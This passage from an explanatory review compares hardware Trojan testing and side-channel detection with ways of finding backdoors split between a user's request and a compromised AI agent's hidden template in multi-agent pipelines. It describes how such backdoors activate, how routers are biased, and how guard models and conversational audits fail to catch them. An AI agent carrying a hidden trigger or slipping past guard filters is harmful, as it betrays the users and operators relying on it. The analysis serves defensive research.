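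The paper is inconsistent about who sets *ρ*. It describes the parameter as controlled by the attacker, but also says that the attacker can't modify the router and can only exploit its sensitivity to wording. Real routers may well be sensitive to wording, since many choose an agent by keywords or by similarity of meaning. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) treats the routing layer itself as a target. One of its attacks manipulates the router's decision, and another uses an agent whose hidden instructions make it misbehave only in certain contexts. Arif and colleagues don't measure how far a key could shift the choices of a working router. They acknowledge that their router is abstract and that the results demonstrate a class of vulnerability, not a weakness in any particular product. For a router that ignores the key, the relevant success rates are 0.22 and 0.19.

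In another of the paper's checks, measured success correlates at 0.995 with the product of two measured quantities, the chance that the key arrives and the chance that the template then takes effect. That product equals the success rate by the rules of probability, so the close agreement was inevitable and does not confirm that the simulation resembles a real pipeline.

### A marker in place of harm

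In these experiments, a run succeeds if a program finds an exact match for the marker in the compromised agent's output. This test is easy to repeat and avoids exposing real accounts, but the success rate measures whether a model follows a harmless instruction in its template. A model that readily prints a marker might refuse to reveal a customer's data, so rates for damaging behaviour could be considerably lower. Arif and colleagues list more realistic measures of harm as future work.

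The marker also affects how to interpret the defence results. Arif and colleagues tested five guard models, PromptGuard-86M and four versions of Llama Guard, as filters on requests before routing or on outputs afterwards. They scored each with F1, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Before optimisation, most models caught some attacks, and the larger versions of Llama Guard did best. After full optimisation, every score fell sharply. Llama-Guard-3-8B still scored highest, while the smaller models' scores dropped almost to zero.

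According to the paper, guard models miss the attack because they inspect one message at a time and neither part of it looks malicious alone. This is convincing for a filter on requests, which has no access to the remote template. The experiment is weaker evidence about a filter on outputs, because guard models check for unsafe content and a marker isn't unsafe. The same filter might do better against a reply that contained someone's account details.

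Attack success on GPT-5-mini was 0.73 with the routing bias at 0.8. An allowlist, which rejects calls to any tool not on an approved list, reduced it to 0.62, and a least-privilege rule, which gives each agent only the segment it needs, reduced it to 0.58. Each restriction lowered false activation, which the paper computes by adding the key-only and template-only rates, from 0.08 to 0.07.

Arif and colleagues conclude that such controls weaken the attack without eliminating it. This makes sense for least privilege, because the compromised agent is supposed to receive the segment with the key. The allowlist result is less informative. An agent needs no tool to print a marker, so blocking tools should hardly affect the measurement. The allowlist would stop a real payload that depended on a forbidden tool, even with the trigger fully activated, but not one that used only permitted tools.

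### Which parallels with chips the literature draws

Arif and colleagues compare their attack with prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) and with single-trigger backdoors, but not with hardware Trojans. The match between a conjunctive backdoor and a distributed hardware trigger is an inference from how the two attacks work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) likens malicious agent add-ons to poisoned software packages, which resemble them more closely than chips do.

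*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that belongs to both fields, a backdoor split between a language model and its accelerator chip that works only when both run together. The attack shows that a backdoor can be split across hardware and software, but not that methods for inspecting chips work on groups of agents. That depends on how similar the two kinds of system are. The four comparisons below are inferences from facts in both literatures.

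### Fixed wires and changing routes

A combinational trigger activates every time a tester sets the chip's wires to the right values. In a pipeline, though, the right request can fail because the router sent a segment elsewhere, so a single harmless reply is weak evidence that a request is safe. At GPT-5-mini's activation rate of 0.22 without routing bias, a tester who already had the right request would need to send it 13 times for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor activate at least once.

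Some agent systems have no central router. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which each agent does part of a task and then chooses which agent continues. The agents belong to different operators, and nobody knows in advance which of them will take part. Other systems in the same family follow a fixed path, which makes them more like a chip. A defender could at least list the agents whose templates a given request will pass through.

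### Exact logic and graded response

A language model lacks the sharp boundary between 1 and 0 that a logic gate has. It may respond to a paraphrase of the key, fail to respond to the key in an unusual sentence, or misbehave when the key is absent.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that backdoors triggered by ordinary words worked on more than 94% of triggered queries in every configuration. They also activated on 0.1% to 1.2% of harmless queries, less often when the trigger had more words. Even at 0.1%, an agent that answered 10,000 harmless queries a day would misfire about ten times. In Arif and colleagues' regimes, the key is either present or absent, so their results don't show how their attack responds to a paraphrase.

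This imprecision helps a defender because accidental activations may expose a backdoor that nobody was looking for. A chip trigger that needs an exact 24-bit sequence activates by accident far less often. But the defender cannot work out from the design exactly which inputs activate the payload, because a template has no equivalent of the truth tables that describe a chip's gates.

Exhaustive testing is no easier. *T* can depend on the whole agent system, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the number of possible combinations makes such testing particularly difficult. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs, as many as there are wire pairs in a 10,000-wire design. An engineer with the netlist has a complete list of wires, but the words of an agent trigger could be in the request, a retrieved document or a stored memory,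 and other words with similar meanings might also work.

### A finished chip and a changing service

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) notes that a Trojan in a manufactured chip is permanent, which makes it costly or impossible to fix. This permanence also helps inspectors. If the Trojan is in the design, every chip made from that design contains it, and inspectors can study one copy for months without it changing.

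A test of a remote agent applies only to the version tested. The owner might replace the template an hour later, and Laws and colleagues' threat model includes honest agents that an attacker compromises while the system is running. Shared add-ons make the problem larger. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, one malicious entry in a skill registry can reach every deployment that installs community skills automatically. Checking a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, would not reveal the harmful behaviour, because a matching hash shows only that the file is the published one, which may itself be malicious.

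A compromised agent is much easier to repair than a compromised chip. An operator who discovers one can immediately stop sending it work, and its owner can restore an earlier template. A detector for agents can therefore be useful even if it finds the backdoor only after deployment, as long as the detector keeps running.

### Visible gates and hidden templates

The buyer of a netlist can list every gate, but a client can't inspect a remote agent's template, which contains half of the trigger. Even reading the template might not reveal the backdoor, because the attacker's text is meant to look harmless without the key.

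The messages between agents are easier to inspect than the signals inside a finished chip. An orchestrator can log every segment it sends, which agent received it and the reply, in readable text. Arif and colleagues recorded routing decisions and the compromised agent's outputs for every episode. But in the systems that Laws and colleagues study, nobody has a complete record of who did what.

Even a full log of messages would omit the prompt that combines the key and the template, because the compromised agent assembles it on its own server. Haider and colleagues ask how many of a chip's signals a defender has to read together. For agents, the answer therefore depends on where the defender looks. On the compromised agent's server, one text contains both parts of the trigger. The client has the key and the routing decision, but none of its messages contain the template, so it cannot complete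 the condition from them, however many it reads together.

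## Testing with inputs

Logic testing is the most direct way to look for a hardware Trojan. The tester tries many inputs and compares each output with what the specification requires. An AES encryption chip is easy to check this way because trusted software can compute the correct output for any input.

A test exposes a Trojan only if it activates the trigger and the payload's effect reaches an output that the tester is watching. Later gates sometimes block that effect, so researchers give a set of tests two scores. Trigger coverage is the share of trial Trojans whose triggers the tests activate. Trojan coverage is the share that also produce a visible error.

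Many studies also assume "full scan", extra wiring that lets a tester load any values directly into the chip's flip-flops instead of searching for a sequence of inputs that would produce those values.

### How quickly rare conditions multiply

Suppose a Trojan activates only when four rare nets take their rare values together, and each net does so on one random input in 10, independently of the others. All four will take their rare values on about one input in 10,000 (0.1⁴). With eight such nets, the rate falls to one in 100 million. For a 95% chance of activating the Trojan at least once, a tester needs about 30,000 random inputs with four nets and 300 million with eight.

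The tester could instead aim at every group of nets that might form the trigger, but the number of groups grows quickly. Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) note in *DETERRENT* that a design with 100 rare nets has 3,921,225 groups of four, and one with 150 has about 20 million. In *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, Lyu and Mishra (2021) count about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ groups for 1,000 rare nets and a trigger of eight. At a billion tests a second, trying each of those groups once would take about 760 years.

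A single input can set many nets to their rare values at once, and so test many groups of nets. The methods below differ mainly in how they search for such inputs.

The independence assumption is rough because nets that depend on the same inputs may often take their rare values together, or may never be able to. If nets were independent and each took its rare value with a probability of exactly 0.1, 100,000 random inputs would activate about 0.1% of eight-net triggers. In Lyu and Mishra's experiments, that many inputs activated none of the sampled triggers in some circuits and all of them in another, where many of the rare nets can take their rare values together.

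### MERO: activating each rare net many times

Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009), in *MERO*, proposed tests that give every rare net its rare value at least *N* times. They reasoned that if each part of an unknown trigger occurs often enough, the parts will probably coincide at some point. The method starts from a Trojan-free netlist and a list of its rare nets:

1. Simulate a large number of random tests (100,000 in the experiments) and count how many rare nets take their rare values in each.
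2. Sort the tests so that those with the highest counts come first.
3. Take each test in turn and flip its input bits one at a time. Keep a flip only if it raises the count.
4. Add the modified test to the final set if it helps at least one net that has not yet reached *N*.
5. Stop when every rare net has reached *N*.

The paper also derives how often a trigger of *q* independent nets should activate:

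*S* = *c* × *N* × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × … × *p*_q

Here *S* is the expected number of activations, each *p* is the probability that one net takes its rare value, and *c* is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the tests. The formula omits the first net's probability because *N* already accounts for it. With *N* = 1,000, *c* = 1 and every probability at 0.1, a four-net trigger should activate once. An eight-net trigger should activate 0.0001 times, so *N* would have to be 10 million for it to activate once. MERO does better than this in practice because it favours tests in which many nets take their rare values together, but wide triggers are still a problem, as the formula predicts.

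In the original experiments, MERO needed an average of 14,534 tests per circuit, about 85% fewer than the 100,000 random tests. For four-net triggers, it achieved 93.5% trigger coverage and 82.8% Trojan coverage. Ordinary manufacturing tests, which look for accidental defects, had only 19.7% trigger coverage. This suggests that a chip can pass a thorough factory test that never activates its Trojan.

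MERO's main advantage over random testing was that it needed fewer tests. Random inputs achieved 88.7% trigger coverage and beat MERO on two of the eight circuits. The triggers did not have to be very rare. The researchers counted a net as rare if its probability was 0.2 or less, and four independent nets at 0.2 coincide on average once in 625 inputs.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested sequential Trojans, in which a two-net condition has to occur several times before the payload activates. With a 32-state counter, average trigger coverage was 92.6% for MERO and 82.3% for random tests. Repeated activation works well against this kind of trigger because every occurrence of the condition advances the counter. A trigger that requires a sequence of steps and resets after a wrong one would be harder to activate.

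### Building tests from compatible nets

MERO's tests are limited by the random tests it starts with. Lyu and Mishra found that some very rare nets almost never took their rare values, even in MERO's final test set. In the c5315 circuit, every rare net reached 1,000 activations, but the tests covered only 50.6% of eight-net triggers.

TARMAC searches for inputs that give several nets their rare values at once, rather than relying on chance. It represents each rare net as a point in a graph and joins two points if some input gives both nets their rare values. The nets in any trigger that can activate must form a clique, a group of points that are all joined to one another. But not every clique is a possible trigger, because three nets can be compatible in pairs without all three being compatible at once. TARMAC therefore picks a net at random and keeps adding others, using a solver (a program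 that finds inputs satisfying a logical condition) to check that one input can still give every net in the group its rare value. When no more nets fit, the solver produces such an input.

That input activates every trigger made only from nets in the group. A group of 200 compatible nets contains about 55 trillion subsets of eight, and one test covers them all. This is why a few thousand tests can cover so many possible triggers.

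The table compares average trigger coverage, with the average number of tests in brackets.

| Study and trigger | Random tests | MERO | TARMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, four nets | 88.7% (100,000) | 93.5% (14,534) | not tested |
| Lyu and Mishra, eight nets | 13.4% (300,000) | 30.7% (19,697) | 93.1% (19,697) |

The contrast was greatest on a small MIPS processor, where random tests activated none of the eight-net triggers, MERO activated 0.2% and TARMAC activated 95.6%. TARMAC generated its 25,042 tests for the processor in less than six hours, or about six and a half minutes on 64 cores. TARMAC's worst result was 66.5%, on the circuit c7552.

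### Learning which nets to combine

Gohil and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to look for the largest groups of compatible rare nets. The program starts with one rare net and chooses others to add. Its reward is the square of the group's size, so large groups count for much more than small ones. After training, a solver turns the largest distinct groups into tests.

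A simple version reached only about 70% coverage on the MIPS processor after 12 hours. Gohil and colleagues then calculated in advance which pairs of nets were compatible, so the program would not waste steps choosing incompatible ones. The final version activated 97% of four-net triggers with 1,304 tests. Their implementation of TARMAC activated all of them, but with 25,000 tests.

Gohil and colleagues report that their method needs 169 times fewer tests on average than TARMAC and an earlier learning method. Two circuits, with reductions of 663 and 514 times, account for nearly all of that average. The median reduction across the seven circuits in the average is about 1.6 times. Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. On c5315, their version of TARMAC activated 61% of four-net triggers, whereas Lyu and Mishra had reported 98.8% for eight-net triggers, which should be harder to activate.

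*SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, October 2026) describes a program that uses graphics processors to generate many inputs satisfying a given condition. For rare conditions, it was about 100 times faster than earlier programs of this kind. It was built for general hardware verification, not for finding Trojans, and the user still has to specify which conditions to target.

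All three Trojan studies drew their trial triggers from the same lists of rare nets that the tests targeted. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos (2016) point out that individually common values can also combine into a rare condition. The three-byte AES trigger described earlier is an example, since each of its 24 bits has the required value half the time. A coverage score of 95% is little evidence that the tests would activate such triggers.

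### Covering arrays

A covering array of strength *t* is a set of tests that contains every combination of values for any *t* inputs. It can be built without assuming which values are rare. *Combinatorial Security Testing Course* gives an example with three on-off switches. The switches have eight possible settings, but the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 contain all four combinations of values for every pair of switches.

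The reduction is much larger with more inputs. For 128 input bits, 11 tests cover all 32,512 possible triggers that depend on two bits, and 17,544 tests cover all of the about 366 trillion that depend on eight. The tests are certain to activate a trigger if it depends on no more input bits than the array's strength, and only on their values at one moment.

Voyiatzis and colleagues tested such arrays on a simulated AES circuit with Trojans that watched up to eight bits of the key. Whenever the array was strong enough to guarantee activation, it activated the Trojan. Arrays of strength six and seven also activated every eight-bit Trojan tested, although those strengths did not guarantee it.

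Random tests did about as well as the array. In one comparison, 17,544 random inputs activated an eight-bit Trojan 71 times, and the array activated it 67 times. This is expected, because a given eight-bit pattern occurs on average once in 256 random inputs. The array's advantage is that it is guaranteed to cover every two-bit pattern. Eleven random tests missed about 5% of them, and any of the missed patterns could be a Trojan's trigger.

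The guarantee requires many more tests as triggers grow. An array of strength *t* needs at least 2^*t* tests, so one for 24-bit triggers needs more than 16.7 million. The guarantee also covers only the inputs the tester controls, not internal nets. If a test exposes a Trojan, the results can help find the trigger. SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022) describes a way to do this using only the tests and their outcomes.

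### Testing a processor without its netlist

MERO, TARMAC and the learning method all need a netlist, which the buyer of a finished processor doesn't have. In January 2026, Hasan and colleagues proposed COVERT, which uses an open-source processor instead. The buyer chooses one that runs the same or similar instructions and looks for rare internal events in it, such as a particular kind of memory error. A language model then writes a short program to cause each event. If the program fails to compile, runs for too long or doesn't cause the event in simulation, the language model receives the error and tries again. The buyer runs the successful programs on the untrusted processor and hopes that they cause similar events there.

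Hasan and colleagues generated their programs with one open-source processor and tried them on two others, which stood in for commercial chips. They counted an event as rare if the signal behind it was active, or changed, no more than 5% of the time. The programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events (83%) on one test processor and 86 of 101 (85%) on the other. They covered from about 60% to nearly 100% of the sequences of events, depending on the part of the processor.

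These results are good for a black box, but they aren't detection rates. The researchers counted single events as combinational triggers, so the 83% doesn't measure how often several separate conditions coincide. They could also look inside the stand-in chips to see whether an event had occurred, whereas a real buyer would have to notice a wrong result from the program. Hasan and colleagues expect coverage to fall when the target has features that the open-source design lacks.

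Of the hardware methods, COVERT comes closest to testing a remote agent. The tester knows what the product is supposed to do and has a similar one to study, but can only send inputs to the product under test and watch how it responds.

### Why an agent pipeline is harder to test

MERO begins by counting how often each net in a circuit takes each of two values. An agent pipeline has no finite list of nets, and a user's request contains nothing to count in this way. TARMAC's main problem is finding conditions that can occur together. This is rarely a problem with text, where almost any two phrases can appear in the same request, but it is hard to know which phrases matter.

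Covering arrays, which are sets of test inputs that together include every pattern of a given size, are also impractical for language models. In hardware, one 128-bit input contains a pattern for every possible choice of eight bits, about 1.4 trillion patterns in all. A text request contains far fewer. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 125 trillion possible three-token phrases, and a request of 1,000 tokens contains at most 998 of them. Covering every phrase would take about 125 billion requests, most of them gibberish.

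A tester could still use a covering array to choose combinations of the settings around the text. With five options each for request type, agent, tool, kind of stored memory and document source, there are 3,125 combinations, but 25 tests can include every pair of values. These tests would catch a backdoor that depends on, say, one agent and one type of request, but would not find a secret trigger phrase. A router might also send a test to a different agent than planned, so the tester would have to record each route and repeat the test until every planned pair had occurred.

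Recognising a wrong answer is harder too, because most requests have several acceptable answers. Testers can check for actions that are wrong regardless of wording, such as a payment to an unknown account or customer data in a message to a stranger, but these checks would probably miss a backdoor that steered travellers to a slightly worse hotel.

A conjunctive backdoor is in one respect easier to test for than its structure suggests. The malicious template, which is half of the trigger, is already in place whenever the compromised agent runs, so the tester only has to get the right key to that agent. Testing the underlying language model alone would miss the backdoor, however many inputs the tester tried, because the template would be absent. If a template sometimes activates without its key, as in some of Arif and colleagues' results, ordinary requests might even expose it.

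### What repeated runs can show

Because an agent backdoor can fail to activate even on the right input, one test per input is not enough. If a suitable input activates the backdoor with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing at least one activation in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 10%, 29 runs give a 95% chance. With *p* = 1%, it takes 299.

If 50 runs produce no activation, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, because by the same formula a backdoor with that rate would go undetected in 50 runs about 5% of the time. A pipeline handling 10,000 such requests a day could then misbehave almost 600 times. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate still consistent with *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*, so a tester who wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean runs.

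All of this applies to one suitable input. A tester with 10,000 candidate phrases who doesn't know which is the key would need 290,000 runs to try each one 29 times. The runs also have to be independent. A router that stores its earlier choice might send all 29 runs to the same harmless agent. If the owner replaces the template halfway through, the earlier runs become irrelevant.

Many of these runs are needed only because of the router, and a tester who can contact each agent directly can avoid them. If GPT-5-mini's template takes effect 73% of the time, as Arif and colleagues' results suggest, three direct runs give a 98% chance of an activation, whereas a tester using an unbiased router needs 13 runs for a 95% chance. Direct access to agents is roughly equivalent to full scan for chips. It requires the tester to send the agent exactly what the pipeline would have sent, including any text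 that other agents would have added.

### Searching for a trigger through conversation

Someone who doesn't know the key can use a program to search for it. *The Adaptive Interrogator* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, July 2026) presents the Conversational Trojan Unmasking System, which audits groups of agents through conversation alone, without access to the models' weights. A "judge" agent questions the others, in a set-up inspired by social deduction games, where players try to work out which of them is secretly an opponent.

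An evolutionary algorithm generates the judge's questions by repeatedly keeping the best candidates and varying them. It searches for questions that make a malicious agent reveal itself while the honest agents behave normally. Khan and colleagues tested the system on Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models. The triggers included particular words, sentence structures and meanings. One type of attack worked through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of answers.

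The reported detection rates reach 100% in specific configurations, with negligible false positives on harmless systems. The 100% figure is a best case and doesn't measure typical performance. The audit takes place in a group of agents, but each Trojan is a single malicious model that misbehaves in certain conversations. None of the listed attacks splits its trigger condition between agents.

It is unclear how well the system would detect a split condition. Evolutionary search works best when nearly right questions score higher than hopeless ones, and a backdoor that had no visible effect until the complete key arrived would score them all the same. Language models are usually less exact, however, so a partial key might slightly change their behaviour. It would also help if the judge could question the compromised agent directly, with the template in place. If the missing part of the key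 had to come from another agent's message, the judge would need to reproduce that part too.

### Recovering triggers from the model itself

The largest body of evidence on unknown triggers comes from TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams received trained models and had to work out which ones had backdoors. The programme's final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, dated 23 January 2026.

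One approach, trigger inversion, works backward from a model to find an input that makes it misbehave. It resembles TARMAC's use of a solver, but a neural network has no exact logic to solve, so the search has to approach the answer gradually. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, was faster but worked much less well on large models.

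According to the report, traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible text inputs, and newer triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation instead of fixed words. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them.

The programme found that models often develop "natural Trojans", weaknesses they pick up from misleading patterns in their training data. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass and then rely on the grass to recognise cows. An input that reliably causes bad behaviour therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, though the weakness is worth fixing either way. Natural Trojans have no real counterpart in logic testing, where an output that contradicts the specification is always a fault.

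TrojAI focused on inspecting individual models after training, so its results don't cover a trigger condition split across agents. In Arif and colleagues' attack, the malicious part is in the template and the model's weights are untouched, so trigger inversion on the model alone would have no planted trigger to recover. A defender could include the template in the search, but normally only the agent's owner has both the template and the weights.

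### Which kinds of testing carry over

Logic testing *transfers in altered form*. Sending requests through the whole pipeline can expose a conjunctive backdoor because, as on chips, the payload has a visible effect once all the parts meet. But testers check for harmful actions instead of comparing outputs exactly, and they repeat each test enough times to put an upper bound on the activation rate. Covering arrays also *transfer in altered form*, as a way to choose which combinations of agents, tools and request types to test.

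Test generation from rare nets does not transfer to AI agents, because MERO, TARMAC and the reinforcement-learning method all depend on a list of two-valued wires and the exact logic connecting them. Conversational search is the nearest substitute, but no one has tried it on a backdoor split between a request and a template, so its detection rates don't show how well it would find one.

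## Measuring side effects

Logic testing cannot find a Trojan that stays dormant throughout the test. Side-channel analysis sometimes can, because a Trojan's physical parts use power and slow signals even before the trigger condition occurs. This is an advantage against a distributed trigger, since the tester doesn't have to work out which conditions form it or make them coincide.

### Why a dormant Trojan changes the chip

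*HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of course slides from the University of New Mexico (UNM), gives a chip's power consumption as

*P* = (½*CV*² + *QV*) × *f* × *N* + *I*_leak × *V*

Here *V* is the supply voltage, *C* is the capacitance of the parts that switch, *Q* is the charge lost in each switch, *f* is the clock frequency and *N* is the amount of switching. The first term is zero if nothing switches. The second is leakage, the small current that flows through every powered gate. It depends on how many gates the chip has, so a Trojan that adds gates adds leakage all the time.

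The trigger's own gates also switch when only part of the condition occurs. Suppose a four-wire trigger computes *a* AND *b* in one gate and *c* AND *d* in another, then ANDs the two results. If each wire is independently 1 in one cycle out of 10, the whole condition occurs on average once in 10,000 cycles, but the first gate outputs 1 once in 100. Each change in that gate's output draws a little current.

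Trojans add delay in two ways. A trigger has to tap the wires it monitors, and each tap adds capacitive load, as Deyati, Chatterjee and Muldrey note in *Trojan Detection in Digital Systems Using Current Sensing of Pulse Propagation*. The extra load makes a wire take longer to change value. The payload may also add a gate to an existing path. In the two-gate Trojan described earlier, the correct output *y* has to pass through the XOR gate even when the trigger is inactive.

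The same switching currents also produce electromagnetic emissions. A small probe can measure these emissions from one part of the chip, whereas the total supply current combines the activity of every part.

### IC fingerprinting

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed a way to look for these effects without taking every chip apart. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (2010), credit them with the first use of side-channel measurements to detect Trojans. The method, IC fingerprinting, has four steps:

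1. Choose a few chips from a batch, run the same inputs through each and record a side channel such as power, temperature or electromagnetic emission.
2. Build a statistical profile, or fingerprint, of the measurements, including how much they differ from chip to chip.
3. Take the sample chips apart layer by layer and compare X-ray scans of the layers with the original masks, the patterns from which the foundry made them.
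4. Run the same inputs through the remaining chips and flag any whose measurements don't fit the fingerprint.

Step 3 destroys the samples, so the measurements have to come first. If the scans match the masks, the recorded measurements become the golden reference for the rest of the batch.

The procedure is suited to catching an attacker at the foundry, particularly one who tampers with only some of the chips. It offers little protection against a malicious vendor. If a purchased IP core contained the Trojan, the masks would contain it too, the scans would match, and the fingerprint would include the Trojan's power consumption as normal. Two cores designed to act together as a Trojan would pass for the same reason.

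In Tehranipoor and Koushanfar's account, each measurement is a sum of four quantities:

measured power = expected power + measurement noise + process variation + Trojan's contribution

Process variation is the small physical difference between chips made from the same design. A Trojan's contribution to the measurement is zero for a genuine chip, so the tester has to decide whether a deviation is larger than noise and process variation can explain.

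Agrawal and colleagues tested the method with power simulations of AES and RSA encryption circuits. According to the UNM slides, the Trojans activated either after a certain time or when a comparator found a match, and the simulated process variation was ±2%, ±5% or ±7.5%. The slides list Trojan sizes of 0.01% to 10% of the chip. Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), give 0.01% to 1.4% for the RSA circuits, so the larger Trojans may have been in the AES circuits.

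Agrawal and colleagues used Karhunen-Loève expansion because comparing power traces directly was not sensitive enough. This technique breaks the variation among genuine chips into separate patterns. A Trojan that hardly changes total power may still stand out in a pattern where genuine chips are nearly identical.

With this technique, Agrawal and colleagues detected Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit. In a chip with a million gates, that is about 100 to 1,000 gates, so the two-gate example would be far too small to detect. They expected that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to design chips differently. Jin and Makris add that the method works best when the Trojan is relatively large and process variation is low. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing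 Probability of BIST* (2015) still gave three to four orders of magnitude as the typical limit of side-channel analysis.

### A toy example with 100 units of current

The numbers in this example are invented. A chip normally draws 100 units of current, and genuine chips vary with a standard deviation of 2%, or 2 units. A Trojan adds 0.1 units. The tester can measure the whole chip or one of 50 regions, each of which normally draws 2 units, also with a standard deviation of 2%.

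| What the tester measures | Normal current | Standard deviation | Trojan's current | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 100 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| A region with the whole Trojan | 2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| One of five regions that share the Trojan equally | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The Trojan is invisible in the whole-chip measurement because it shifts the reading by only 0.05 standard deviations, far less than the ordinary difference between two genuine chips. Measuring only the region that contains the Trojan makes it 50 times as conspicuous, because the background current is 50 times smaller.

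Measuring each region separately also creates more chances for false alarms. If the tester flags any region more than 2.5 standard deviations above normal, each region of a genuine chip has about a 0.6% chance of being flagged. With 50 regions that vary independently, the test would flag about 27% of genuine chips. It would still catch the compact Trojan only about half the time. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms but cause the test to miss more Trojans.

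Scattering the Trojan over five regions reduces the shift in each to 0.5. Adding the five measurements would raise the shift to about 1.1, again assuming independent variation, but the tester doesn't know which five of the 50 regions to add, and there are more than two million possible combinations. A physically scattered Trojan is therefore harder to find by regional measurement.

### Why more measurements do not solve the problem

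Measurement noise changes randomly from one reading to the next, so averaging many readings reduces it. If a single reading in the toy example has an error of about 1 unit, the average of 10,000 readings has an error of about 0.01 units, which is a tenth of the Trojan's current.

Averaging repeated readings doesn't reduce process variation, because it is a fixed property of each chip. A chip that draws 102 units instead of 100 will do so in all 10,000 readings. The tester might measure a chip's draw very precisely as 102.1 units and still not know whether the last 0.1 comes from a Trojan or from slightly different transistors.

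Averaging measurements over many chips reduces random process variation, which helps the tester if every chip contains the Trojan. The tester would need about 3,600 chips for the whole-chip shift to reach three standard deviations, and would also need to know what a clean design should draw to well within 0.1%. The UNM slides describe a delay-based version by Ismari, Lamech and colleagues (2016), which averages measurements over chips and compares the results with a simulation of the clean design. If the foundry had altered only a few chips, averaging would make the Trojan harder to detect because those chips would contribute almost nothing to the average.

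### When a smaller Trojan is easier to find

Jin and Makris measured delay instead of power. Each path through a chip has its own delay, and even a small Trojan may noticeably slow the path it touches. They simulated a circuit for DES, an older encryption standard, with an area equivalent to 3,147 simple gates. For each simulated chip they recorded 10,432 delays, one for each of 64 outputs under each of 163 test patterns.

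For each of the 64 outputs, the researchers reduced the delays to three numbers, plotted 990 genuine chips as points in three-dimensional space and drew the smallest convex surface around them. A chip passed only if its point for every output lay inside or near that output's surface.

The method detected all 600 chips with a comparator Trojan that occupied 0.13% of the circuit, but only 36% of the 200 chips with a counter Trojan that occupied 0.76%. The comparator's payload placed an extra gate directly in a signal path, while the counter only added load to a wire. For delay measurements, how a Trojan connects to the circuit can therefore matter more than its size. A trigger that taps many wires affects many paths, but perhaps each one only slightly.

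Jin and Makris report no false positive rate. They built the surfaces to enclose the 990 genuine chips, so those chips can't be used to estimate how often a new genuine chip would fall outside. A new chip has to fall inside all 64 surfaces, so the rate might not be small. The circuit was also tiny compared with commercial processors, which have many more paths to measure.

### Using a chip as its own reference

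Two regions of the same chip came off the same production line at the same moment, so process variation often affects them in similar ways. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing* (2010), use this similarity to cancel much of it. The tester chooses inputs that make one region busy while the others stay quiet, measures the current, and repeats this for each region. For regions *i* and *j*, with currents *I*_i and *I*_j, the comparison is

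*S*_ij = (*I*_i − *I*_j) / *I*_i

Suppose two regions normally draw 4 and 2 units, so *S* is 0.5. In a chip that draws 10% more current throughout, they draw 4.4 and 2.2, and *S* is still 0.5. If the second region contains a Trojan that adds 0.1 units, *S* falls to 0.475. If the Trojan added current to every region in proportion to its normal draw, *S* would not change, so this method too works better when the Trojan is compact.

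Du and colleagues choose inputs with a method like MERO, so that rare nets take their rare values many times and the trigger's gates switch. The payload doesn't need to take effect. In simulations with Trojans smaller than 0.01% of the circuit, they detected 94.1% of infected chips for an arithmetic unit, with a false positive rate of 0.9%, and 93.4% for a digital filter, with a false positive rate of 2.3%.

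They also tried the method on ten FPGAs, chips that users can configure after manufacture. Two contained a Trojan that occupied 0.08% of the area, and the measurements separated both from the other eight. But the eight clean chips also set the limits for the test, so the experiment provides no independent estimate of false alarms. Despite its name, the method therefore still uses golden chips, or simulations in their place, to determine how much difference between regions is normal.

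Comparing a chip with itself at two times removes the need for a golden reference. *Golden free hardware trojan detection with high sensitivity* applies this method to sequential Trojans and reports that it cancels process variation completely. A clean circuit should draw the same current each time it repeats an operation, but a Trojan's counter may have advanced in between and changed the current. The paper reports tests on three simulated designs and several FPGAs. A combinational Trojan stores no record of earlier events, so it would probably draw the same current both times.

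Other methods replace the golden chip with a statistical model. *LASCA* (2020) uses machine learning to predict path delays, partly because power measurements reveal only fairly large Trojans. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) also analyses delays, and warns that process variation can hide a small Trojan even from a tester who has golden chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope* (2022) uses clustering to group similar images of a chip's magnetic field, which requires no examples of clean chips.

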